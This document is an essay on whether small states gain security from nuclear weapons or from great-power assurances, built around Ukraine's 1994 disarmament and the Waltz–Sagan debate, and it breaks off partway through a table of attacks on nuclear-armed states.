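# Nuclear Weapons and the Security of Small States: Ukraine's 1994 Disarmament and Its Use as an Analogy for AI

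## Deterrence, assurances and the Ukrainian case in brief

A state that cannot match its main rival's conventional forces has two well-known ways to try to stay safe: holding nuclear weapons or relying on promises from stronger states. Strategists have argued about this choice since the early Cold War, and since 2014 largely with Ukraine in mind. Ukraine had a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal on its soil when it became independent in 1991. It gave the weapons up in a deal that included written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and twenty years later Russia seized part of its territory. People cite Ukraine in arguments about Iran, North Korea and South Korea, and lately about competition in artificial intelligence.

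"Small state" here means a state whose non-nuclear forces are far weaker than its main rival's. Ukraine covers more land than Germany, and Pakistan has more people than Russia, but both are small states in this sense because their main rivals are Russia and India respectively. Such states can also combine the two approaches, as Britain does by having its own nuclear weapons and belonging to NATO, or look for a third, as Ukraine has done since 2022 by fighting with a conventional army and foreign arms.

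### A state's own weapons

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Conventional forces can deter, but nuclear weapons especially appeal to weak states, because a state can use them to make war ruinous for an enemy it could not defeat. A country whose army would collapse within weeks could still destroy several of the invader's cities if its warheads, missiles and chain of command survived long enough.

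That proviso explains why strategists care about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack on them. An arsenal that a rival can wipe out in one surprise strike deters poorly, and in a crisis it gives the rival a reason to strike early. States protect their weapons by putting them on submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. China long kept its warheads in storage, apart from its missiles. But Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that China may now have up to 34 warheads with its operational forces, some of them perhaps on a submarine at sea. They think China is doing this to strengthen its second-strike capability.

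Nine states have nuclear weapons. The warhead figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Usable" warheads are those in military stockpiles, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. The last column is a rough judgement based on the general history of each case.

| State | First test | Usable warheads | Total | Conventional strength when it armed |
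|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Not the weaker side |
| Russia (then the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Not the weaker side on land |
| Britain | 1952 | 225 | 225 | Weaker than the Soviet Union |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 | Weaker than the Soviet Union |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 | Weaker than the United States and the Soviet Union |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 | Weaker than China, stronger than Pakistan |
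| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 | Weaker than India |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 | Weaker than the United States and South Korea |
| Israel | None acknowledged | 90 | 90 | Outnumbered by its Arab neighbours, but stronger in battle |

Most of the nine nuclear-armed states built their weapons while facing a stronger rival. Pakistan is an especially clear case. Its weapons programme took shape after the 1971 war, in which India defeated it and its eastern half became Bangladesh. India fits the pattern only if its main rival was China, which had beaten it in a border war in 1962. Israel is harder to place because its neighbours had far more people and soldiers, but its army defeated three of them in six days in 1967, around the time historians think it assembled its first bombs. Britain and France were weaker than the Soviet Union but had American protection through NATO, so neither relied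 on its own arsenal alone for its survival.

Estimates of the smaller arsenals are uncertain because most of these governments publish almost nothing about them. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads. They put its arsenal at about 90, partly because it has a limited number of aircraft and missiles to carry them. North Korea may have produced enough material for at least 90 warheads and assembled about 60. The researchers also observe that no country except the United States and Russia currently sees a need for more than a few hundred.

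The law treats the nine nuclear-armed states unequally. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All members except the recognised five join as non-nuclear-weapon states and renounce nuclear weapons. In return, the five undertook to work towards disarmament, but many members doubt that they have. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) records that the treaty's review conference closed in May 2026 without an agreed final document, for the third time in a row.

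The treaty had no category for a new state with another country's warheads on its land, which left Ukraine in an awkward position in 1991. Mariana Budjeryn, who wrote a history of Ukraine's disarmament, makes this point in an Arms Control Today interview, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022). If Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have defied a rule that nearly all of its potential friends supported.

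### Other states' promises

The strongest promise a weak state can obtain is a security guarantee, a commitment to defend it if it is attacked. NATO members have given one another this guarantee, and the United States has given it to Japan and South Korea. When the protector threatens to retaliate with nuclear weapons on an ally's behalf, strategists call this extended deterrence, or a nuclear umbrella. The United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Europe as part of its umbrella over NATO.

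A promise of nuclear protection can be vague. In September 2025 Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement, but their joint statement did not confirm that it included nuclear protection. According to Kristensen and Korda, Pakistan's defence minister suggested his country's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, but also reportedly described nuclear weapons as "not on the radar" of the pact. In Europe, doubts about American protection have led France and Britain to coordinate more closely, and in July 2025 they declared that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both.

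A security assurance is weaker than a guarantee. It is a political promise to respect a state's security, or to consult or seek help for it, with no duty to defend it. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate Ukraine's disarmament, explained the difference at the Brookings Institution's 2014 panel *The Budapest Memorandum at 20*. He argued that, for an American, a guarantee means a commitment of military force. Ukraine received assurances, which he said meant that the "82nd Airborne was not coming". The 82nd Airborne is a US Army parachute division that responds to emergencies abroad.

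Assurances come in two kinds. A negative assurance is a promise not to attack. In 2022, for example, the United States restated its pledge never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT that meet their obligations under the treaty. Diplomats often use the term only for nuclear pledges, as does the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proposed Internationally Legally-Binding Negative Security Assurances (NSAs)*. Here the term also covers a promise not to invade with ordinary troops, because that promise mattered most to Ukraine.

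A positive assurance is a promise to help. The standard example dates from June 1968, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were urging other states to sign the NPT. States outside the alliances wanted binding promises of both kinds. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the three powers refused because they feared for their own alliances and nuclear doctrines, and made unilateral statements instead. The UN Security Council welcomed their intention to "provide or support immediate assistance" to any non-nuclear member that suffered nuclear aggression or the threat of it, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *Negative security assurances*. That wording does not cover an invasion with conventional weapons. Robert Einhorn, a Brookings non-proliferation specialist who spoke alongside Pifer, described a further weakness in promises to seek Security Council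 action. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto such action, and those five are the NPT's nuclear-weapon states.

Writers differ slightly in how they use these terms. Hoffman, in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, treats an assurance as a statement of what a state will refrain from doing and a guarantee as a statement of what it will do, which leaves no category for positive assurances. A guarantee, unlike an assurance, carries a duty to help defend the victim, but that duty leaves room for judgement. Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, allies regard an attack on one as an attack on all, but, as Pifer pointed out, each ally chooses its own response.

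### The Ukrainian case by date

On 16 July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament declared sovereignty and pledged not to accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had an estimated 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers on its territory. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ukraine*, it never had operational control, the technical ability to order and carry out a launch. On 5 December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, which gave Ukraine security assurances of both kinds, and Ukraine joined the NPT the same day. The last warhead left for Russia on 1 June 1996. In 2014 Russian troops entered Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula on the Black Sea, and Russia declared it annexed on 18 March. Russia began a full-scale invasion on 24 February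 2022. These dates come from the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. The war was still going on in December 2026.

The 1,900 strategic warheads were three times as many as China has today. Comparisons like this are a large part of what makes the story persuasive, but they use the number of weapons on Ukrainian soil, not the number Ukraine could have fired.

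### Two lessons, and why they are separate

One common lesson is that Ukraine would have been safer as a nuclear power, and that a weak state with a deterrent within reach should keep it. Budjeryn gives the popular version, in which Ukraine had the world's third-largest arsenal, "gave it away for nothing, and now look what happened", and considers it incorrect but understandable. Many Ukrainians have come to share this view. Hoffman cites polls in which about 30 percent wanted to retain nuclear weapons in 1994, while 73 percent wanted to restore them in December 2024. The idea has also spread beyond Ukraine. In June 2026, SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warned that influential people, including some national leaders, were advocating nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

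The other lesson is "assurances are worthless". On the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said, "This document has not worked for a single day" (Interfax-Ukraine, *Zelenskyy*, 2024). A year later, his foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, wrote that Ukraine "no longer trusts empty promises" (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine no longer trusts empty promises*, 2025).

"Keep the weapons" and "assurances are worthless" are separate claims, though speakers often combine them. The first is counterfactual. Testing it means asking whether Ukraine could have turned the weapons it inherited into a working deterrent, what other governments would have done to it in the meantime, and whether Russia would then have held back. The second is about promises that governments actually made, and it can be judged by their wording and by how the signatories behaved. The 2022 invasion is nearly conclusive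 evidence that Russia's promise did not restrain it, but it does not directly show how Russia would have treated a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

Even if assurances are worthless, Ukraine could still have been right to disarm, provided the weapons were unusable or too expensive to keep. Pifer makes roughly this argument about the weapons in Averre (2026), *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*. He says that most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia, that replacing it would have cost a huge amount, and that NATO and the European Union would probably have been cool toward a Ukraine that kept them. A state that distrusts assurances can also seek a firmer commitment instead of building a bomb. Hoffman wants the United States to stop offering Budapest-style promises and replace them with a binding treaty that has means of enforcement.

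Even if Ukraine should have kept the weapons, assurances could still be worth something to it and to the many states that have no arsenal to keep. Einhorn expected the memorandum's failure to lower the value only of the relatively weak kind of assurance it contained. Pifer argued in 2014 that the memorandum obliged the United States to help Ukraine, including with lethal arms. Such help is much less than a deterrent but more than nothing. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum as president, wrote on 5 December 2026 that Ukraine had every right to expect the other signatories to honour their commitments, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026).

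Budjeryn treats the two lessons separately. She thinks Ukraine was right to disarm, but that the assurances were weak and that the United States and Britain then made too little use of them. Calling the assurances "worthless" obscures a difference between the signatories. Russia broke a negative assurance outright, while the American and British promises of help committed them to little. Better drafting might have strengthened those promises. It could not have made Russia keep its own word, though a firmer commitment from the other two might have changed the consequences Russia expected for breaking it.

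## How a small arsenal could deter a stronger state

People who think Ukraine should have kept its weapons rely on a theory that French officers worked out in the 1950s. It holds that a country with a few dozen warheads can deter one with thousands, because the stronger side would lose more than the weaker country is worth. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz later made the general case for weak states in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), and most of the debate since then consists of attacks on his version or defences of it.

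### The French idea

France was allied with the United States, faced a far stronger Soviet opponent and had a recent memory of invasion. IRIS (2026), a French research institute, dates the political decision to build a bomb to 1954. It attributes the decision less to mistrust of Washington than to a view of alliances as "useful, but never absolute". Waltz thought mistrust was France's strongest reason to arm. Once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, Europeans began to doubt that the United States would risk those cities to defend Europe.

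Pierre Gallois did more than any other officer to turn this doubt into a doctrine. In 1953 and 1954 he worked at NATO headquarters on plans to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies with nuclear weapons. He then lobbied French politicians, and in the spring of 1956 he explained his thinking to Charles de Gaulle, who was then out of office, according to Le Rubicon's *Defense europeenne vers la fin dune dissuasion francaise chimiquement pure* (2024). Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, credits him with the idea of *dissuasion du faible au fort*, or deterrence of the strong by the weak. The French defence ministry's library still describes his book on the subject (Gallois 1960) as the foundation of French nuclear strategy.

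Gallois argued that because a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army, an attacker has to weigh the value of a conquest against what it would lose even if it won. Under this theory, which he called proportional deterrence, the threatened damage has to exceed the value of the prize. France was a smaller prize for Moscow than the United States was, so France could deter with a smaller threat. The size of the attacker's arsenal matters little unless the attacker can use it to disarm the defender first.

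De Gaulle reportedly said that within ten years France would be able to kill 80 million Russians, and that nobody lightly attacks a people who can do that, even if the attacker could kill 800 million French in return.

According to the Kirkus Reviews review of his book *The Balance of Terror*, Gallois defined dissuasion as the value of the weapons multiplied by the threatened nation's intention to use them, so it is zero if either factor is zero. The reviewer objected, as others have since, that such a strategy amounted to "a permanent poker game" and doubted that the players would always be sane and free from error.

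### Waltz's general case

Waltz began by distinguishing deterrence from defence, which works by making an attack hard to carry out. A purely deterrent force does nothing to stop an army that is already on the move. The state that owns it tells potential attackers, "Although we are defenceless, if you attack we will punish you".

Waltz thought the threat of very little punishment would be enough to deter an attack. In the 1960s the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted the United States to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Waltz considered such targets absurdly high. He discussed a 1979 study that cast doubt on China's ability to deter the Soviet Union. China's 120 to 160 medium- and intermediate-range missiles were unreliable, its 80 bombers were obsolete, and Soviet intelligence had probably located nearly all of them. Waltz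 argued that locating nearly all of them was not enough, because a few missiles might still hit Russian cities. He could think of no political aim worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and then possibly Moscow.

Waltz argued that a disarming strike is hard because the attacker has to know how many warheads there are, where they are, and that nobody will move or fire them first. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American air commanders promised they could destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles on the island, but would not promise to destroy them all. Waltz suggested that a new nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies while letting other governments infer that it had more.

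Waltz also thought deterrence was cheap. He saw nuclear weapons as Pakistan's alternative to a ruinous conventional arms race with India. In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) still held that nuclear weapons gave their owners the possibility of "security at reasonable cost".

### A simple model

A short formula makes the argument easier to check. Suppose a stronger state is considering an attack that would bring it a gain of G. The defender has n nuclear weapons, and each has a chance s of surviving the attacker's attempt to destroy it and then reaching its target. There is a chance q that the defender will retaliate at all. If at least one weapon gets through, the attacker suffers a loss of L. The defender deters the attack when

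q × [1 − (1 − s)^n] × L > G

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one weapon arrives. Each weapon fails with probability 1 − s and all n fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − (1 − s)^n.

Suitable values for illustration are s = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 10G, since nobody can measure the real ones. With twenty weapons, the chance that at least one arrives is 88 percent, and the attacker's expected loss is 1.76G, which is more than it would gain. With five weapons, the chance falls to 41 percent and the expected loss to 0.82G, which is less than it would gain. Seven is the smallest number of weapons that makes the expected loss exceed the gain. The size of the attacker's own arsenal affects the result only if the attacker can use those weapons to lower s.

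An s of 0.1 can be realistic. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, called the nuclear balance precarious because a weapon must survive the first strike, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory and penetrate the defences there. If the chances of completing those four steps are 40, 80, 80 and 40 percent, only about one weapon in ten gets through.

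The formula's most doubtful assumption is that each weapon's fate is independent of the others. Weapons that share a base, a commander or a radio link tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose all twenty are at one base, with a 10 percent chance that they all get through and a 90 percent chance that none do. An average of two weapons still arrive, but the attacker's expected loss drops from 1.76G to 0.2G. Spreading twenty weapons over many sites can therefore deter an attacker more than adding another hundred to the same base.

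The result also depends heavily on L. Waltz believed that leaders are deterred by even a slight risk of losing cities, which amounts to setting L far above 10G. At L = 100G, a single weapon with the same s and q gives an expected loss of 2G, which is enough to deter. Much of the disagreement over how many weapons are enough is about the ratio of L to G.

### Whether the defender would retaliate

A small state facing invasion by a nuclear-armed neighbour would probably have to use nuclear weapons first, knowing that the neighbour could destroy it in reply. Once the invasion has begun, firing the missiles may only lead to the country being destroyed rather than occupied. An attacker that expects the defender's leaders to see this may invade anyway. Strategists call this the credibility problem, and it is why q in the example is only 0.2.

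Waltz replied that critics should consider the attacker, who only has to believe that retaliation is possible, not that it is certain. He borrowed the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", arguing that no government can be sure another will stay rational during a catastrophe. In the example with twenty weapons, a q of about 11 percent would be enough to deter an attack.

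A weak state's nuclear threats may also be easier to believe than a strong state's. The United States has had to persuade Moscow that it would risk Chicago to defend Hamburg, while a small nuclear state claims only that it would fight for its own existence. Waltz argued that such a state's threat to use everything it has is plausible because it could lose so much so quickly in a conventional war. He added that people usually care more about keeping their own territory than an invader cares about taking it.

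French governments have dealt with the problem partly by refusing to say what would make them use nuclear weapons. President Emmanuel Macron announced in 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal for the first time in decades, but he kept this deliberate ambiguity and sole French control over the weapons, according to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026). Ambiguity keeps q above zero for many kinds of attack without committing a president to national suicide over any one of them, but an opponent may underestimate q.

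### Limited attacks and the stability-instability paradox

Small attacks are much harder to deter. Suppose the aggressor wants only a border district worth 0.3G. Few people would expect the defender to risk annihilation over it, so let q be 0.02. With twenty weapons, the aggressor's expected loss is now 0.18G, less than the gain, so deterrence fails. Building more weapons would not help, because even if one were certain to arrive, the expected loss would be only 0.2G. The defender would have to raise q above 0.034 or hold the district with ordinary troops.

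Waltz conceded this, writing that "Where territorial claims are shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run". He cited a colleague who could not imagine Israel committing suicide to keep Hebron or Mount Hermon, and concluded that a state relying on nuclear deterrence should keep its territorial claims modest. That is reasonable advice for a state holding occupied land, but it is little use to one whose neighbour starts disputing a settled border. Diploweb's *Nuclear deterrence* similarly argues, in terms close to Gallois's, that deterrence has to be proportional to what is at stake, so nuclear weapons alone cannot prevent every conflict.

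A patient aggressor could also take a country piece by piece. Four seizures worth 0.3G each add up to 1.2G, more than the value of the full attack that twenty weapons deterred, while the expected losses add up to only about 0.7G. This works only while q stays low. After the second or third seizure, the defender's leaders may conclude that the country's survival is at stake, and the aggressor cannot know in advance when that will happen.

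Strategists call the broader pattern the stability-instability paradox and usually trace it to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder in the 1960s. When two rivals can each destroy the other, neither expects the other to let a small fight grow into a nuclear war, so small fights become safer to start. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) describes India and Pakistan in much these terms. He considers all-out war to change the borders unlikely, but does not rule out cross-border terrorist attacks, military retaliation and escalation from there. The South Asian case suggests that the weaker side can also exploit the paradox by using its arsenal as cover for small attacks.

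### Three ways to use a small arsenal

The number of warheads a state has is a poor guide to how it plans to use them. In *Posturing for Peace*, Narang (2010) distinguishes three postures among regional nuclear powers, those other than the two superpowers. A state with a catalytic posture has a few weapons and relies on the prospect of their use to make a patron, usually the United States, intervene on its behalf. Under assured retaliation, a state relies on a second-strike capability to deter nuclear attack. Under asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use nuclear weapons first, and early, against a conventional invasion. The table shows the states that Arms Control Wonk (2015), a specialist blog, lists under each posture in its discussion of Narang's work.

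| Posture | States | What changes in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | South Africa, Israel and Pakistan at first | The patron's possible response adds to the attacker's expected loss |
| Assured retaliation | India and China | s rises, but q stays near zero for a conventional attack |
| Asymmetric escalation | France, and Pakistan since 1998 | q rises for a conventional attack |

Assured retaliation offers limited help to a small state that mainly fears invasion, because it is meant to deter nuclear attacks. India and China can rely on it partly because they have very large armies. The catalytic posture requires a patron with something at stake, and it leaves the state dependent on another government's decision, which many states want a bomb to avoid. Asymmetric escalation suits such a state best, and Narang finds that it deters conventional attack better than the other postures.

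It is also the most dangerous of the three. To make the threat of early use believable, a government has to keep weapons ready and may have to let officers near the front decide when to fire them. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Roundtable 7 17*, Narang says his own book has a disturbing implication: the posture's apparent success may encourage others to adopt it, despite "the heightened risks of inadvertent nuclear use".

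### Sagan's objections

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks Waltz's theory goes wrong by treating a state as a single sensible person. The two set out their cases in their 1995 book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan points out that the military organisations that run nuclear arsenals follow routines, protect their budgets and hide their mistakes. A government may therefore want a safe and survivable force and still not get one.

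Sagan's evidence on survivability comes largely from the superpowers, which had more money and experience than any newcomer. US Navy leaders resisted the missile submarines that became the safest part of the American arsenal, because they feared for their traditional ships. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages about submarine patrols through an undersea cable and put up a beach sign telling fishermen not to anchor there, and American submariners found the cable and tapped it. China tested a bomb in 1964 but, by Sagan's account, had no reliable second-strike capability until the early 1980s, partly because the officers in charge of its missiles wanted more missiles and did little to hide the ones they had.

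Egypt's air force in June 1967 is a non-nuclear example of a force that was large but vulnerable to a first strike. It had twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser counted on it to deter an attack. But its officers parked the planes wing to wing and ended dawn patrols at 7:30 every morning. Israel struck at 7:45, while the pilots were at breakfast.

Sagan also argues that officers tend to see war as likely in the long run and prefer to fight it early, on their own terms. Senior American commanders pressed for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union well into the 1950s. President Eisenhower refused, asking a group of officers in 1954 what they would do with a victory that left a starving wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Sagan worries that some nuclear states have no civilian leader who can refuse such demands, because the military runs or dominates the government.

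The most alarming cases involve accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, air defence officers received word that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because an operator had loaded a test tape into the system. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. Safety measures could also create dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling over its early-warning radar in Greenland to confirm whether an attack had begun. An accidental explosion there would have looked like such an attack.

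Sagan expects new nuclear states to do worse. They have less money for safety features, and they often build their weapons in secret, without outside scrutiny. Many border their main enemy and would have only minutes to judge a warning. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them may give subordinates permission to fire. Saddam Hussein did this with chemical and biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Officers were to fire at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. During that war, an American conventional strike near Basra caused an explosion so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments contacted Washington about it.

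### Waltz's replies and the points in dispute

Waltz had answered many of these worries in 1981 and stood by his answers. He argued that new nuclear states would take care of their weapons because an accident could bring retaliation. Existing nuclear states had kept control of theirs even when their forces were crude and their hostility bitter, and he saw no reason to expect worse of newcomers. He suspected that many Western fears about new nuclear states came from old imperial contempt. He thought soldiers might be more cautious than civilians because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like. He also doubted that factions in a civil war would find a target for nuclear weapons.

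On survivability, Sagan and Waltz disagree about what an attacker has to know. Sagan shows that armed forces often leave their weapons exposed and that opponents find out. Waltz's argument requires only that no opponent can be certain of destroying every weapon, and Sagan's cases seldom contradict that. Israel's strike in 1967 wrecked Egypt's air force, but a few surviving bombers would have mattered enormously if they had carried nuclear bombs. Sagan's argument is strongest for very small arsenals, so a state that is just starting to arm is in the worst position. A shared routine or a single base can let an attacker destroy five or even twenty weapons at once, but it is much less likely to let an attacker destroy a hundred weapons on trucks and submarines.

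In a related exchange, Waltz attributed the superpowers' huge arsenals to decades of "fuzzy thinking", since rational governments would have stopped building much earlier. Sagan replied that if fuzzy thinking can lead a state to build far more than it needs, it can also lead one to build an inadequate force. Sagan's argument is stronger, because Waltz's prediction that new nuclear states will protect their weapons depends on their being more competent than he judged the American and Soviet governments to be.

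The history of preventive war is more ambiguous. American generals had the bias Sagan describes, but American presidents overruled them. Whether that is reassuring depends on who makes the final decision in the country concerned. Waltz's theory omits such domestic differences. In 2014, a commenter on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argued that an unreliable chain of command can itself make an enemy cautious. That is possible, but a state that deters this way also exposes its own people to the danger of unreliable control over its weapons.

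The historical record cannot settle the dispute about accidents. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and the nine nuclear-armed states have held weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. But if each state ran a 1 in 200 risk of an accidental detonation every year, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of none in those 500 years. The same annual risk would give a single state an 18 percent chance of an accidental detonation over forty years. Readers can cite the absence of accidental detonations in support of Waltz or the near misses in support of Sagan, and their choice may depend on how much they already trust organisations.

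Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That argument is reasonable if the question is whether the world should want more nuclear states, but a government deciding about its own security also has to consider that staying unarmed can end in catastrophe. A country that faces a serious chance of conquest might reasonably accept a one in 200 yearly risk of an accident, but the same risk is harder to justify for a country mainly worried about losing a border province, which nuclear weapons probably would not protect.

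## What the record of nuclear-armed states shows

Waltz and Sagan argued from logic and from individual episodes. Since 2009 political scientists have also tried to measure what nuclear weapons do for the states that hold them. Their results often seem to contradict one another, partly because they study four different outcomes: whether an arsenal prevents conquest, whether it prevents smaller attacks, whether it helps its holder resist other states' threats, and whether it makes the holder's own threats more effective. The evidence differs a great deal among these outcomes, and a small state usually cares most about preventing conquest.

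### Conquest

No foreign army has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. How far the weapons explain this depends on how often conquest would have happened without them. Since 1945, foreign armies have overthrown the governments of roughly a dozen states, including Cambodia in 1979, Kuwait in 1990 and Iraq in 2003. The world's states have existed for a combined total of about 12,000 years in that period, so the rate is about one conquest per thousand years. The nine nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a combined total of about 500 years. At that rate, there would have been a 61 percent chance that none of them would be conquered during those years even if the weapons had made no difference.

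The average state may be a poor comparison, because governments that build nuclear weapons often do so because they fear a particular enemy. If each of the nine would have faced a 1 in 100 risk of conquest every year without the weapons, the chance of no conquests in their combined 500 years would be less than 1 percent. The weapons would then very likely explain why none was conquered. But the United States was never in that much danger. Israel and Pakistan may have been, but they account for less than a fifth of the 500 years.

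A selection problem affects every study described below. Threatened governments are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which can make the weapons look as if they attract conflict. Rich and powerful states can build them more easily, which can make the weapons look useful in crises that those states would have won anyway.

### Statistical studies of war and smaller attacks

Most of the statistical work compares pairs of states, year by year. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) covers every pair in the international system. Rauchhaus found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both states have nuclear weapons, but that military disputes and wars are more likely when only one has them. He also found more risk-taking in minor disputes between nuclear-armed states, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

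Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined these results using methods they considered more suitable and allowing for earlier conflict between the two states. They found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war, and contrasted this with earlier work implying that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to. Numbers that large tend to appear when one group in the data has almost no wars, because a standard model can then push the ratio towards infinity without fitting the data any worse. With so few nuclear-armed pairs and so few wars, however, a study could easily miss a real effect, so Bell and Miller's finding does not show that nuclear weapons have none.

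*No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) uses data for 1954 to 2010 that contain 13,813 pairs of states in which neither had nuclear weapons and only 44 in which both did. On a conflict scale from 0 to 6, the average was 0.25 for the nuclear-armed pairs and 0.01 for the unarmed ones. Most unarmed pairs are more like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about, so the gap doesn't show that nuclear weapons make conflict 25 times worse. At the other extreme, India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of all the conflict among nuclear-armed pairs but less than 2 percent of the observations, and they had fought three wars before either had a usable weapon.

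Bailo and Goldsmith therefore examined the rivalries between India and Pakistan, China and India, and the United States and North Korea. For each, they built an artificial pair from other hostile pairs, weighted so that its conflict record matched the real one as closely as possible up to the date when both rivals had nuclear weapons, and then compared the two records after that date. India and Pakistan had more conflict than their artificial pair, but the other two rivalries did not. The method avoids comparing rivals with countries that are not hostile to each other, such as Tanzania and Turkey. However, wars are so rare that the artificial pairs match the real ones only loosely, and the data include only a few years of a nuclear-armed North Korea.

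Studies of pairs of states can also hide whether nuclear weapons deter attacks on their holder, which is what a small state most wants to know. If the weapons made their holder more aggressive and its enemies more cautious, the total amount of fighting might not change. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, tried to separate the two effects by reanalysing Bell and Miller's evidence. Bell and Miller had found more low-level conflict in pairs with one nuclear-armed state, apparently because a state expands its interests once it has nuclear weapons. Suh found that this result depended on questionable assumptions about how alike the pairs were. The evidence for deterrence held up better, with other states less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes.

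In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) reached a similar result with a different method. They studied every international crisis from 1945 to 2000 and tried to correct for two kinds of selection. Opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to use violence, but crises were about as common as before. In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, Gartzke and Jo (2009) also accounted for some states being more likely than others to acquire nuclear weapons. They found little effect on how often states get into disputes, but nuclear-armed states did receive more diplomatic recognition. Fox and colleagues reran Gartzke and Jo's data and code in 2020 and got an identical estimate for recognition. That confirms the calculation, though countries such as the United States and China would attract embassies even without nuclear weapons.

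Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter*, objects that most of these studies treat all nuclear weapons as equal. When he divided regional nuclear powers by posture, only asymmetric escalation, the threat to use nuclear weapons early against an invasion, deterred both the start of conflicts and their escalation. Small arsenals alone deterred little, and even a secure ability to retaliate did not reliably deter conventional attacks. This result is important for small states but fragile, because only France and Pakistan have had that posture, and France also had NATO allies. Some reviewers of Narang's later book, in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, argued that a state's security situation explains most of its choice of posture. If so, that situation could also explain how often other states attack it.

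In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found it significantly more likely between nuclear-armed states. A state that dares not invade its rival may instead arm rebels or support another country's war. The finding suggests that researchers who counted only direct clashes may have missed a great deal of conflict.

### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

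States without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear-armed ones many times. The table lists the best-known attacks and two rounds of fighting between India and Pakistan.

| Attack | What the attacker hit | What it did not attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967 | A ground invasion of Israel's pre-1967 territory |
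| Argentina on Britain, 1982 | The Falkland Islands, a distant British territory with about 1,800 people | An attack on Britain itself |
| Pakistan on India, 1999 | Mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir | An offensive elsewhere along the border |
| Ukraine on Russia, 2024 | Part of the Kursk region, just across the border | An advance on Moscow |
| Iran on Israel, 2024 and 2025 | Air bases and, in 2025, cities | A ground attack, for which it had no common border |
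| India and Pakistan on each other, May 2025 | Air bases and other targets well inside each other's territory | A ground invasion |

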